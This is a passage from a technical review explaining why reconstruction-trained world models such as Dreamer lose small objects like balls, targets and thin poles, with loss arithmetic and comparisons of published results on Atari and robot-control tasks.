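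The method hides patches with high predicted error more often, so it may work poorly for a ball that fits inside one patch. If that patch has a high predicted error, the ball will be fully hidden more often, and a fully hidden ball teaches the encoder almost nothing. Hiding the difficult parts makes more sense for an object that covers several patches, where other parts can stay visible. Wang and colleagues also point out that patches with fine noise can have high errors, so with a pixel loss the hardest patches may not contain the main object.

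Masking whole objects would have the same difficulty with a ball whose position doesn't depend on its surroundings. *Context Matters* (2025) notes that cutting an image into patches requires no knowledge of its content, and uses objects as the units of reconstruction instead. This may teach a model how objects relate to their surroundings, but the model still can't infer the ball's position from them.

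Video can get around this problem because neighbouring frames can show where a hidden ball was or will be. If the mask changes from frame to frame, recording the ball when it is visible helps to predict it when it is hidden, so the loss rewards encoding its position. Some of the video methods that Wang and colleagues review deliberately prevent this kind of shortcut. MGMAE estimates motion and moves the mask along with the hidden content, while MGM uses the motion data already stored in compressed video. Such masks may encourage a better understanding of large objects, but they could remove the clues that make a small independent ball's position worth encoding.

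## How the Dreamer loss weighs a small object over time

A Dreamer-style world model predicts each frame's latent from the earlier ones, and the KL term in its loss penalizes only the information that the prediction missed. The penalty for encoding a ball that moves predictably is therefore much smaller in a sequence than in a single image.

### A memory, a prediction and a correction

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its state has a deterministic part h, which serves as memory, and a stochastic part z, which is a random sample. With x for the frame and a for the action, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe a time step of DreamerV3 like this:

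1. A recurrent network updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The prior, p(zₜ | hₜ), predicts a distribution for the latent before the frame arrives.
3. The posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), corrects that prediction using the frame, and the model draws zₜ from it.
4. The decoder redraws the frame from hₜ and zₜ, while smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

The policy is trained on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. These have no frames to correct the prediction, so the model draws each latent from the prior. The ball can therefore disappear from an imagined sequence even if the posterior encodes it well.

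Information about the images reaches the memory only through earlier values of z. Once the memory contains the ball's position and speed, z doesn't have to encode them again. The decoder and the policy receive both the memory and z, so someone who probes only z could wrongly conclude that the state omits the ball.

### The terms of the loss

For each time step, DreamerV3's loss is

L = image + reward + continuation + 1 × dynamics + 0.1 × representation

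The image term is a squared error summed over all colour values. The last two terms contain the same KL divergence, between the posterior and the prior, but they train different networks:

dynamics = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p))

representation = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. The dynamics term therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, and the representation term makes the posterior easier to predict. Because of the weights, the prior adapts more than the posterior. Burchi and Timofte explain that DreamerV2 introduced this kind of balancing to encourage an accurate prior.

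The max(1, …) gives the model one free nat per step, so neither term has a gradient when the KL divergence is below 1 nat. Hafner and colleagues use the free nat to avoid latents that are trivial to predict but contain too little information about the frame. They note that games where individual pixels may matter need a weak penalty on information, whereas complex 3D scenes need a stronger one. Combining the free nat with a low representation weight let them use the same settings for both.

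The representation term adds 0.1 to the encoder's loss for each nat beyond the free nat. With the image loss scaled as before (σ² = 1), this corresponds to βσ² = 0.1, well below the ball's single-image threshold of 0.55. Even in a single frame, encoding the ball's exact position would add at most 0.69 to this term and lower the image loss by 3.84. The dynamics term can also influence the encoder indirectly, since earlier latents affect the prior through the memory.

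The latent has enough room for the ball too. It consists of discrete symbols, usually 32 in Dreamer, each with 16 to 96 possible values depending on model size. The 200-million-parameter model uses 64 values, or ln 64 ≈ 4.16 nats per symbol, so two symbols could specify any of the ball's 1,024 positions, and 32 symbols could carry at most about 133 nats per frame. The actual limit is slightly lower because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each symbol's probabilities to keep the KL divergence from growing too large.

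### Paying once for a moving ball

Prediction makes the ball worth encoding even at the higher value βσ² = 1, where a single-image VAE leaves it out. Suppose the prior can predict the ball's motion exactly after the first frame. Encoding the ball's position then adds 6.93 nats to the loss once and lowers the image loss by 3.84 in every frame. After two frames, the image loss has fallen by a total of 7.68, which is more than the 6.93 added.

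The prediction doesn't have to be this good:

| What the prior can predict | Nats in the first frame | Nats in later frames | Encoding pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact position | 6.93 | 0 | Frame 2 |
| The exact position, once frame 2 shows which of four directions the ball took | 6.93 | 1.39 in frame 2, then 0 | Frame 3 |
| The position to within two cells horizontally and vertically | 6.93 | 3.22 | Frame 6 |
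| Nothing | 6.93 | 6.93 | Never |

Encoding the ball eventually lowers the total loss if specifying its position takes less than 3.84 nats per later frame on average, which is enough to choose among about 46 equally likely positions. Encoding a ball with half the contrast reduces the reconstruction loss by only 0.96 nats per frame, but if the model predicts the ball's motion exactly, the total loss is still lower from the eighth frame on. DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 frames, over which encoding the full-contrast ball reduces the reconstruction loss by 246 nats.

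The KL term therefore distinguishes predictable changes from unpredictable ones, while the image loss does not. Encoding a flickering background requires new information in every frame, but encoding a ball in steady flight requires almost none. The KL penalty alone therefore can't explain why a ball is missing from a well-trained sequence model.

### Why the ball can still be missing

There are several other possible causes, and each suggests a different test:

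| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The ball's training signal is too weak early on | A temporary increase in the weight of the ball's pixels gets it into the latent, and it stays there afterwards |
| The prior hasn't learned the motion yet | Frames redrawn from the posterior show the ball, but imagined frames lose it even in straight flight until training has gone on for longer |
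| Bounces are unpredictable | Imagined frames lose or misplace the ball mainly after bounces, and longer training doesn't help |
| The network is too small | A larger network encodes the ball after the same number of updates on the same data |
| Too few frames show the ball | More such frames help even when the number of updates stays the same |

Okada and Taniguchi favour the explanation that the signal is weak, and DreamerV3's settings don't rule it out. As in a VAE with the same KL weight, narrowing the ball's location down to 100 possible positions adds more to the KL term than it removes from the reconstruction loss, even with the free nat. Learning the exact position gradually therefore raises the total loss at first.

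Learning to encode the ball can also stall because the prior can't learn the ball's motion until the latents encode the ball. At βσ² = 1, encoding the ball doesn't lower the loss until the prior has learned at least some of that motion. The lower representation weight removes this obstacle for an encoder that finds the ball's exact position, but not for one that approaches it gradually.

Encoding the ball still lowers the total loss when its bounces are unpredictable. If the ball can leave the paddle in any of four equally likely directions, the bounce adds 1.39 nats to the loss, while drawing the ball correctly in one frame lowers it by 3.84. Unpredictable bounces matter more in imagined sequences, because DreamerV3's prior draws each symbol independently, given the memory. Suppose two symbols together encode the ball's position, and both differ between two equally likely outcomes. Half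 of the draws will then combine a symbol from one outcome with a symbol from the other. The decoder may never have been trained on that combination, and could draw the ball somewhere else or not at all.

The free nat may worsen the problem. If the posterior is certain and the prior gives the correct latent a probability of 37%, the KL divergence is 1 nat and the dynamics term stops training the prior. At 37% per step, an imagined sequence would match the true latents for all 15 steps only about three times in ten million. This is a pessimistic case because many mismatches might be harmless. Training also resumes if other changes in the frame push the KL divergence above 1 nat.

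The effects of network size and data are hard to separate. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and a 3D navigation task. Larger models reached higher scores with less experience. A model that loses the ball because it is too small might therefore also improve with more data. But these experiments measured only scores, so they don't show what the latents contained.

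*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* comes closer to a controlled test. It trained DreamerV3's world model twice on a fixed recording of 100,000 steps, once with the normal loss and once with an extra loss on the ball's pixels. Network size and the number of updates stayed the same. New policies learned only from images generated by the frozen models, then played the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The extra loss raised the average score from −19.2 to −13.4.

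The weak signal was therefore probably part of the problem, though each average comes from only three world models. The rest of the gap to 21 must have other causes. The paper's results also don't show whether network size matters, because its five world models differ in architecture as well as in size, which ranges from about 10 to 220 million parameters.

### The reward term as a counterweight

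The reward term favors encoding objects that affect the reward, regardless of their area. If scoring a point depends on the ball, a model that doesn't encode the ball will predict the reward badly. The continuation term can have the same effect when missing the ball ends the episode.

This counterweight is usually small, because the reward is a single number. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in one frame out of 50 and 0 otherwise. If the loss is half the squared error, always predicting the average reward gives a loss of about 0.01 per frame. The ball's pixels alone contribute 3.84, nearly 400 times as much.

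But the reward loss can favor encoding a rough position, which the image loss hardly does. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the ball is in the left half of the image and 0 otherwise. Recording only which half the ball is in barely changes the image loss, but it lowers the reward loss by 0.125 and, with DreamerV3's weights, raises the KL loss by at most 0.07. The reward therefore makes an approximate position worth encoding, and the model might then learn the exact one. A reward that depends on distance would also encourage finer distinctions.

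*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that when DreamerV2 was trained on Meta-world robot tasks, its reward loss was two orders of magnitude smaller than its image loss. DreamerV3 predicts rewards by classifying them into bins, which makes the reward loss larger, but on RLBench that loss was still two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss.

Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made DreamerV2 learn much faster. To find out whether the latents had changed, Ma and colleagues trained models with different reward weights on the same recorded experience, then fitted a nonlinear probe to predict from the latents the positions of the objects that mattered. The probe's error was lower at the higher reward weights. A better policy collecting better examples can't explain this, because every model had the same data.

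In one attempt, the robot failed to lift a lever. The model with the normal reward weight wrongly predicted that the lever would move with the arm, while the model with a reward weight of 100 predicted both the lever and the reward correctly. This is just one attempt, and the lever isn't as small as the ball, but it shows that a predicted image can look plausible and still be wrong about what matters most, in this case whether the lever moved.

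### Rebalancing the loss automatically

The best reward weight differed between tasks, so Ma and colleagues let the model learn the weights. Their method, HarmonyDream, minimises

Σᵢ [Lᵢ / σᵢ + ln(1 + σᵢ)]

where i runs over the image, reward and KL losses, and each σᵢ is a learned positive number. A large loss gets a small weight, 1/σᵢ. If the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the weights settle at about 0.01 and 0.62, so the reward counts about 62 times as much relative to the image as before. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps very small losses from getting enormous weights, which had made training unstable.

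HarmonyDream treats the whole image as one loss, unlike the VAEs discussed earlier, which learn a noise variance for the pixels. If a model learns one variance for the pixels and another for the reward, each colour value ends up counting as much as the reward, so a 64×64 image counts 12,288 times as much as the reward. HarmonyDream worked better than this alternative in a comparison on three tasks.

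HarmonyDream scales the whole image loss, so the ball's pixels keep the same weight relative to the rest of the image. Multiplying that loss by 0.01 reduces the benefit of drawing the ball by the same factor. If the new weights get the ball into the latent, this is more likely because the ball affects the reward.

On Meta-world, HarmonyDream succeeded in more than 75% of attempts at Push and more than 90% at Assembly, while ordinary DreamerV2 learned no useful policy for either. On RLBench, it raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on Push Button and by 50 on Reach Target. Each result combines five training runs.

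Ma and colleagues also added the method to DreamerV3 and tested it on the 26 games of Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows 400,000 frames per game:

| Score | DreamerV3 | With HarmonyDream |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 53 |
| Gopher | 4,936 | 13,043 |
| Pong | 18 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, as a share of human performance | 108% | 136.5% |
| Median, as a share of human performance | 42% | 67.1% |

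Gopher alone accounts for about half of the increase in the mean, so the median better reflects the general improvement. Pong had little room to improve. Ma and colleagues found only small gains in Crafter and on the standard DeepMind Control Suite, which have clean images with prominent objects. This fits the idea that the image loss was crowding out small objects, although faster learning of rewards could help in other ways.

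*DyMoDreamer* (2025) had less success with this kind of rebalancing. It added a similar loss to a modified DreamerV3 with three extra loss terms. The learned weights matched the fixed ones only in Pong and did worse in Krull, Boxing and Road Runner. Ma and colleagues had seen little or no improvement in these games, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. They still suggest that learned weights aren't always better than fixed ones.

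Rewards can't fully replace the image loss. When Ma and colleagues removed it from DreamerV2, the agent learned less well and its results varied widely between runs. In a separate test on recorded data, the model without the image loss even predicted rewards less accurately, with an error of 0.416 compared with 0.379 for the model that kept it. Hafner and colleagues also found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning from reconstruction. The weight on the reward loss can still be too low, even if the image loss contributes most to performance.

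### Sparse rewards and training without rewards

A higher weight on the reward loss doesn't help if the reward never varies. In Freeway, the agent receives no reward until it has crossed several lanes of traffic. Before the first crossing, a network that always predicts zero reward makes no error, so its loss is still zero when multiplied by 100. DreamerV3 scores 0 on Freeway in Atari 100K, with or without HarmonyDream, probably because it fails to explore. But that score also means that the reward gives the encoder no information about the traffic.

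Rare rewards cause a milder version of the problem. If the agent earns one point every 500 frames, ignoring the cause of the reward adds only about 0.001 per frame to the reward loss. Even a weight of 100 raises this to only about 0.1, compared with 3.84 for the ball's pixels.

Burchi and Timofte also train their model to identify the agent's previous action, which helps when rewards are extremely sparse. This pushes the encoder to record whatever the agent controls, such as a paddle or a robot arm. It does much less to make the encoder record a ball in free flight or a fixed target, since neither depends directly on that action.

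In reward-free pretraining, the world model learns before anyone has chosen a task, so its loss has no reward term. A later task may supply only a goal image. Ferraro and colleagues describe how some agents, such as LEXA, then calculate rewards by comparing latents instead of learning to predict rewards from the environment. If the latent omits the ball, these rewards won't reflect it either, so they can't correct the omission.

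## Reported cases of missing balls, poles and other small objects

Published cases of missing objects vary widely in the strength of their evidence. Neither a reconstruction without the ball nor a low score proves that the latent lacks the ball. The few most convincing cases compare two models that differ in only one respect.

### Brick walls, road tiles and fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) remarked on an early case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, a second paper on the agents from *World Models*. They trained one VAE on frames from a car-racing game and another on frames from a version of Doom in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs. The Doom VAE reproduced the detailed brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't matter for the game. The car-racing VAE failed to reproduce the road tiles that the agent is rewarded for visiting.

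No measurement supports this observation, and the two VAEs are hard to compare. The Doom latent had 64 dimensions and the car-racing latent had 32. The images also vary in different ways. In this version of Doom the player only moves left or right, so a single number, the player's position, may account for most of the change in the walls. A latent could then describe the bricks with little information, however detailed they are. The racing game, by contrast, generates a new track for every attempt.

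Losing the tiles also did little harm. The full agent averaged 906 points over 100 races, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Drivers probably need to see the edges of the road more than the tiles. The Doom model also got the number of monsters wrong, but the agent survived an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, above the 750 needed for success.

The Doom experiments contain a better-documented case of missing objects, but the encoder didn't cause it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the Doom agent entirely on sequences that the memory network generated, with adjustable randomness. When the randomness was very low, the monsters never shot fireballs, whatever the agent did. The agent survived for 2,086 steps on average in the generated game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 of a random policy. With more randomness in training, it averaged 1,092 steps in the real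 game.

These runs differed only in the randomness of their predictions, so the fireballs disappeared during prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the network got stuck on outcomes in which no fireball forms. Evidently, a small object can vanish from generated frames even when the encoder is not the cause.

### The ball in Breakout and Pong

The same uncertainty applies to the missing Breakout ball in *Drama*, because those frames also come from predicted latents. Wang and colleagues' smallest world model, XS, has about 7 million parameters and often left the ball out. A larger model, S, drew the ball in most frames and scored much higher. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to its stronger autoencoder.

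The S model has twice as many filters in each autoencoder layer and a larger state in the network that predicts the next latent. Either change could have restored the ball. A simple check would be to redraw real frames with the XS model, without any prediction. If the ball appeared, the encoder would not be the problem.

Wang and colleagues compared the two sizes on four games chosen to emphasise small objects. The S model did much better in Breakout and BankHeist, about the same in ChopperCommand, and worse in Kangaroo. A larger model therefore doesn't reliably help in games of this kind.

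In Pong, the XS model drew the ball in most generated frames and scored 15, the same as a human player. In Breakout it scored 7, compared with 30 for a human and 2 for random play. Wang and colleagues suggest that Breakout is harder because of its multicoloured bricks. The player removes bricks during the game, so the latent has to record which ones are left, whereas a wall that never changed would need no latent capacity. Each brick is also larger than the ball. The suggestion therefore fits the pixel-loss account, though Wang and colleagues call it a hypothesis that needs systematic analysis.

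Other results in the same paper show that these scores also depend on how the recorded frames used for training are chosen. The XS model normally uses a special method to choose them. When Wang and colleagues chose frames uniformly instead, the Pong score fell from 15 to 3 and the Breakout score rose from 7 to 11, although the model's size and the games' appearance stayed the same.

Another reason Breakout scores are a poor guide to what a latent contains is that papers report different scores for the same agent. For DreamerV3, Wang and colleagues list 10, Ma and colleagues' HarmonyDream paper lists 24, and Burchi and Timofte list 31. These differences are as large as many of the effects researchers try to explain. Burchi and Timofte's decoder-free agent, MuDreamer, scored 34 in Breakout and tied with DreamerV3 at 18 in Pong, so removing the pixel loss made little difference to the score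 in either game.

The 2026 Pong study is better evidence than any of these comparisons between model sizes because it added a loss on the ball's pixels and kept the network the same.

### Five tasks with a small ball, target or connector

The term "object vanishing" comes from work on robot tasks. Okada and Taniguchi compared Dreamer with Dreaming, a version without a decoder, on five simulated tasks in which Dreamer's reconstructions left out or misplaced something small. In Cup-catch, the small object is the ball. Reacher-hard and Finger-turn-hard have small targets. In UR5-reach, an industrial robot arm has to move its tip to a random position, and in Connector-insert, a robot has to push a millimetre-sized connector into a tight socket.

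Dreaming replaces the reconstruction loss with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The model predicts latents up to three steps ahead and must pick the matching image for each one from a batch. Dreaming still predicts rewards, and its policy learns the same way as Dreamer's.

The table gives the average score and standard deviation over four training runs, with ten attempts each. The limit was 100,000 environment steps for cup-catch and about 500,000 for the other tasks.

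| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cup-catch | 698 ± 350 | 925 ± 48 |
| Reacher-hard | 8 ± 33 | 868 ± 272 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 264 ± 368 | 752 ± 325 |
| UR5-reach | 652 ± 230 | 845 ± 147 |
| Connector-insert | 169 ± 348 | 629 ± 391 |
| Reacher-easy | 947 ± 145 | 905 ± 210 |
| Finger-turn-easy | 689 ± 394 | 661 ± 394 |

The clearest case is Reacher-hard, where Dreamer almost never succeeded. It did very well on Reacher-easy, which has a larger target. RAD and DrQ, two agents that use images but no world model, scored 783 and 616 on Reacher-hard, so the small target was visible enough to learn from.

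The other gaps are less certain. The standard deviation exceeds 300 on three of the five tasks, and each average comes from only four training runs. Dreaming even scored higher on Finger-turn-hard than on the easy version, so the noise is probably large.

Scores alone can't show that an object is missing from the latent, since a smaller target is harder to hit as well as to see. Okada and Taniguchi therefore also compare reconstructed images. Dreamer's reconstructions have small parts missing or in the wrong place, whereas a decoder they fitted to Dreaming's finished latents drew the important positions and orientations correctly. Together, the images and scores are more convincing evidence than either alone. Ferraro and colleagues varied the size of Reacher's target, and their results support the same conclusion.

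Dreamer's result on cup-catch looks more like slow learning than a permanent loss of the ball. Dreamer had only 100,000 steps in this comparison. Burchi and Timofte quote a score of 957 for DreamerV3 after a million steps, close to the 967 that Deng and colleagues reported for Dreamer.

### Removing the decoder is not enough

Okada and Taniguchi conclude that Dreaming overcomes object vanishing because it has no decoder. But Dreaming differs from Dreamer in another important way. It trains on random crops, 64×64 windows cut from 72×72 images. It chooses one window for the images that go into the encoder and another for the images it has to match. Okada and Taniguchi also trained Dreaming without the crops, on three of the tasks:

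| Task | Dreamer: decoder, no crops | Dreaming without crops | Dreaming with crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-catch | 698 | 866 | 925 |
| Reacher-hard | 8 | 11 | 868 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 264 | 114 | 752 |

On Reacher-hard, removing the decoder without adding crops made no real difference. On Finger-turn-hard, the decoder-free agent did worse than Dreamer until it had the crops. Removing the decoder seems to have helped by itself only on Cup-catch, and Dreamer's scores there varied so much that this is doubtful.

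Dreaming's score on Reacher-hard depended on how it predicted future latents as well as on cropping. For the matching task, it uses a separate linear network to predict them, which is meant to keep the latents of consecutive frames close together. When Okada and Taniguchi used the world model's own nonlinear predictor instead, the score fell to 232. Predicting one step ahead instead of three reduced it to 234, and replacing the crops with random colour changes reduced it to 121.

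It isn't clear why cropping helps so much. Okada and Taniguchi think it makes the matching task harder, so that the encoder has to extract features useful for control. Without crops, the model may be able to match images by the exact pixel position of something large, such as the arm. A random crop makes exact positions unreliable, but it moves the arm and the target together, so the distance between them, which the agent needs for control, stays the same. This would explain why random shifts don't make the encoder discard the target's position.

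The three agents that did well on Reacher-hard, Dreaming, RAD and DrQ, all used random crops. No agent without crops scored above 121, with or without a decoder. The results show that Dreaming's training method works and that a decoder isn't necessary for success, but not whether the decoder was an obstacle on this task. The missing experiment is Dreamer with both its decoder and random crops.

Burchi and Timofte's experiments also suggest that what replaces the decoder matters more than removing it. MuDreamer learns by predicting rewards, future returns and the agent's previous actions. Across 20 tasks with plain backgrounds, it scored an average of 785, compared with 740 for DreamerV3, which has a decoder. Without the predictions of returns and actions, MuDreamer's average fell to 505.

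MuDreamer's gains were not limited to small objects. Its largest advantage over DreamerV3 (860 against 353) was on Quadruped Walk, a task with a large four-legged robot. On Reacher Hard it scored 733 against 499. Burchi and Timofte took the DreamerV3 scores from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may also have contributed to the gaps.

### Thin poles and robot arms

A thin object can be difficult to redraw even if it covers more pixels than a ball. Suppose a pole is 1 pixel wide and 20 pixels long, with the same contrast as the ball in the earlier example. Leaving it out adds 38.4 to the squared error, five times as much as leaving out the ball. But drawing it one pixel to the side adds twice as much, 76.8. If the encoder captures the pole's position only roughly, training therefore does little to make the decoder draw it clearly.

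Okada and Taniguchi report that thin poles also vanished in their swing-up tasks, in which the agent must raise a hanging pole. Dreaming scored 811 against Dreamer's 432 on Pendulum, 267 against 98 on Acrobot and 465 against 317 on a version of Cartpole with rare rewards.

Later results support these cases less strongly than they support Reacher-hard. In *Dreaming V2*, Okada and Taniguchi (2022) rebuilt both agents with newer components and trained each eight times. Dreamer then scored slightly higher than Dreaming on Acrobot (382 to 359), but Dreaming still led on Reacher-hard (743 to 247). Dreamer's Reacher-hard score had risen from 8 to 247, which shows that changes other than removing the decoder can help, though most of the gap remained. In Burchi and Timofte's comparison, DreamerV3 and MuDreamer both scored about 807 on Pendulum after a million steps, so DreamerV3 had no obvious difficulty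 with that pole.

The 2022 paper mainly introduces DreamingV2, which combines a decoder-free loss with a latent made of discrete symbols. The paper tests it on five simulated robot-arm tasks, three of them with photorealistic images. In the four tasks other than UR5-reach, the arm must reach for a toy brick, lift an object, open a door or insert a peg in a hole. Small objects are also missing from DreamerV2's reconstructions of these scenes.

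Because the experiment varied both the decoder and the type of latent, it separates their effects better than the first paper did. These are the average scores:

| Task | Continuous latent, decoder | Continuous latent, no decoder | Discrete latent, decoder | Discrete latent, no decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5-reach | 701 | 752 | 704 | 776 |
| Reach-duplo | 5 | 145 | 149 | 199 |
| Lift | 134 | 174 | 165 | 327 |
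| Door | 154 | 319 | 190 | 383 |
| PegInHole | 354 | 353 | 376 | 436 |

The decoder-free agent scored higher in nine of the ten pairs, but on PegInHole, removing the decoder helped only with a discrete latent. On Reach-duplo, where Dreamer failed almost completely, switching to a discrete latent helped as much as removing the decoder, so a reconstruction loss can contribute to failure without making success impossible.

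Two other decoder-free agents, DreamerPro (Deng et al.) and TPC (Nguyen et al.), did worse than DreamerV2 on all five tasks. Both used continuous latents, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them, but it again shows that dropping the decoder doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The robot-arm results also don't depend only on small objects. Some of the largest gains came on the Door task, where the handle is small but the door is large. Okada and Taniguchi attribute the decoder's difficulties to the visual complexity of 3D scenes, and the advantage of discrete latents to the sudden changes when a robot touches something. The results are better evidence that complicated scenes are hard to reconstruct than that small size causes the failures.

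All of these robots are simulated. DreamingV2 learned within 500,000 steps, which would take a real arm about seven hours, but the paper doesn't test one. It also notes that little research has applied world models to real robots. Evidence about tools and grippers is therefore limited. Real cameras also add noise, shadows and changes in lighting, which could make small objects easier or harder to lose.

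### When the floor disappears instead

A decoder-free loss can leave out important things too. In the Walker, Cheetah and Hopper tasks, the camera follows a running or hopping robot, which therefore stays in the middle of the image. The robot's speed is visible mainly in the movement of the floor pattern behind it. In the first comparison, Dreamer did much better than Dreaming on all three:

| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming |
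|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 955 | 469 |
| Cheetah-run | 781 | 566 |
| Hopper-hop | 172 | 78 |

When Okada and Taniguchi fitted a decoder to Dreaming's latents for Cheetah-run, the checkered floor was missing from the reconstructions. They suggest that the robot's posture is enough to tell the images apart, so the encoder barely needs to record the floor to do the matching task.

A pixel loss, by contrast, tends to keep the floor, because it covers a large area and changes as the robot moves. In these tasks, that background contains the information the agent needs. Both kinds of loss keep whatever makes their training task easier, whether or not it is useful for control.

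Models trained without a decoder do not always lose the floor. DreamingV2 scored 768 on Cheetah Run and 857 on Walker Walk, much closer to DreamerV2's 811 and 951. Okada and Taniguchi attribute this to the discrete latent. MuDreamer scored 873 on Cheetah Run, compared with 729 for DreamerV3, and the two were almost equal on Walker Walk.

In some of MuDreamer's reconstructions of Walker Run and Cheetah Run, the floor turns into a flat surface. Burchi and Timofte describe the floor as unnecessary information, but in these tasks it can reveal the robot's speed. With the KL weights that produced the flat floors, MuDreamer averaged 601 over 20 tasks instead of 785. The paper doesn't establish whether the missing floor contributed to the drop, so it is too early to call the omission harmless.

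### When a video hides the robot's body

With a video in the background, a reconstruction-trained model can leave out objects much larger than a ball. When Burchi and Timofte used the same kind of driving videos as Deng and colleagues for the background, DreamerV3 reconstructed background details on Walker Run, Finger Spin and Quadruped Run but left out the robot's body. MuDreamer's reconstructions showed the body in front of a blurred or single-coloured background.

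These pictures are more informative than the Breakout frames because they are reconstructions of real observations, so errors in predicting the future can't explain the missing bodies. MuDreamer's decoder had no influence on its latent, yet it could draw the body from it. The scores agree with the pictures:

| Task with video background | Random policy | DreamerV3 | MuDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | 26 | 79 | 433 |
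| Finger Spin | 1 | 97 | 644 |
| Quadruped Run | 9 | 109 | 735 |
| Cup Catch | 32 | 28 | 905 |

The sizes of the errors make this plausible. In the earlier examples, ignoring a video background whose values vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 492 to the squared error, while ignoring a body that covers 5% of a 64×64 image and typically differs from the background by 0.4 adds only about 98. The background produces five times as much error as the body, which is itself far larger than the ball.

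DreamerV3 seems to have lost the ball in Cup Catch, where its score fell from 957 with a plain background to 28 with the videos, slightly below random play. Its score also fell from 901 to 3 on Hopper Stand, where the main object is the robot's body. A model that loses whole bodies may also have lost the cup, so the Cup Catch score doesn't establish that the ball's size was decisive.

Giving more weight to the reward loss doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In a separate comparison on six tasks, Burchi and Timofte multiplied this loss by 100, apparently for DreamerV3 as well as MuDreamer. DreamerV3 averaged 101 on these tasks, compared with 100 in the main experiment. By contrast, a similar increase made DreamerV2 learn much faster on Ma and colleagues' robot tasks. The error from reconstructing the video may be too large for the extra weight to help, or the agent may have earned too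 little reward.

Dreamer also made little progress with video backgrounds in Li's comparison, which is a better test of the loss because the three agents differed only in how the world model learned its latents. They used the same type of world model and learned their policies in the same way. However, Li reports only scores, not reconstructions, so it's unclear whether Dreamer left the robot's body out of its latents, encoded it badly or failed for some other reason.

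Li's more successful agent uses a form of contrastive learning that might suit small objects. It compares the latent with features from separate patches of a future image, weighting every patch equally. A ball could therefore matter a great deal in its own patch, even if it adds little to the whole image. Li's three tasks involve running, walking and spinning an object with a finger, so they don't test this directly.

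Every agent that Burchi and Timofte tested failed on Reacher Hard, which has a small target, when the background was a video. MuDreamer, DreamerPro and TPC, which have no decoder, scored 13.5, 9.4 and 7.0. DreamerV3, which has one, scored 10.6, and a random policy scored 7.4. MuDreamer reached 914 on Reacher Easy with similar backgrounds, so the videos alone don't explain its failure. The smaller target also makes rewards rarer, which could hold back an agent whatever loss it uses for the images.

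## Experiments that change the loss

If a small object goes missing because its pixels contribute too little to the loss, giving those pixels more weight should bring it back. Testing this is better than comparing different agents, provided the data, network and amount of training stay the same. Ferraro and colleagues ran this kind of test by rescaling the target's loss, and the result supported the explanation. Many other experiments change several things at once or measure only scores, so we learn less from them about what the latent contains.

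### Ignoring pixels that are already right

One simple change doesn't single out any object. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, trained a network to predict a game's next frame and reward from the last four frames and the player's action. Their agent, SimPLe, then learned to play inside this network. They replaced the usual loss on each pixel with

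max(loss, C)

where C is a constant. When a pixel's loss falls below C, small changes in the prediction no longer affect the result, so the pixel stops contributing to training.

In one version, the network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible colour values, and C is 0.03. Since −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03, a pixel stops affecting training once the network gives its correct value a probability above about 97%. Suppose the network in the ball example gives the correct value a probability of 1% for the ball's 12 values and 97% for the rest of the 12,288. The background then adds about 370 to the unclipped loss and the ball about 55, but with clipping only the ball affects training.

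For squared error, C is 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, clipping removes errors smaller than about three brightness steps. On the scale used in the ball example, such errors add up to at most 1.9 over the whole image, a quarter of the error from omitting the ball, so clipping removes less competition here. It also doesn't remove the larger errors from a background that the network predicts badly. The error from a brightness drift of 13 steps counts in full until the network has mostly learned the drift, and the error from an unpredictable video always counts.

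Kaiser and colleagues found clipping the loss crucial, as measured by how accurately the model predicted rewards and whether the agent learned successfully. They conjecture that clipping keeps training from fine-tuning large areas of background, so that it can improve small but important areas, such as the ball in Pong. The improvement is consistent with this explanation, but neither measure shows whether clipping restored the ball. The network also has skip connections, which carry image details past its narrow middle layers, so it could reproduce the ball without encoding it in a short latent.

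Kaiser and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, where the penalty on information in the latent is too weak. In a VAE-style version of their model, the best weight for the KL term varied by game and was usually between 0.00001 and 0.001. With a weight this small, the latents used in training could differ greatly from the random ones the model draws when it predicts, which made the predictions worse. A low KL weight may therefore get an object into the latent without ensuring that it appears in generated frames.

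### Five frozen models of Pong

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* examined what ordinary training produces before changing any loss. It reproduced five agents and froze their world models. A separate policy, trained in the real game, then chose actions from the frames each model generated. The table shows one fault from each model and the results of a second test described below. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

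| World model | What it predicts | Example of a fault | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Latents | The ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Pixels | The player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | Latents | The ball and paddle interact wrongly | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | Image symbols | The ball reverses for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
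| STORM | Latents | The paddle doesn't respond properly to actions | 18.7 | −21.0 |

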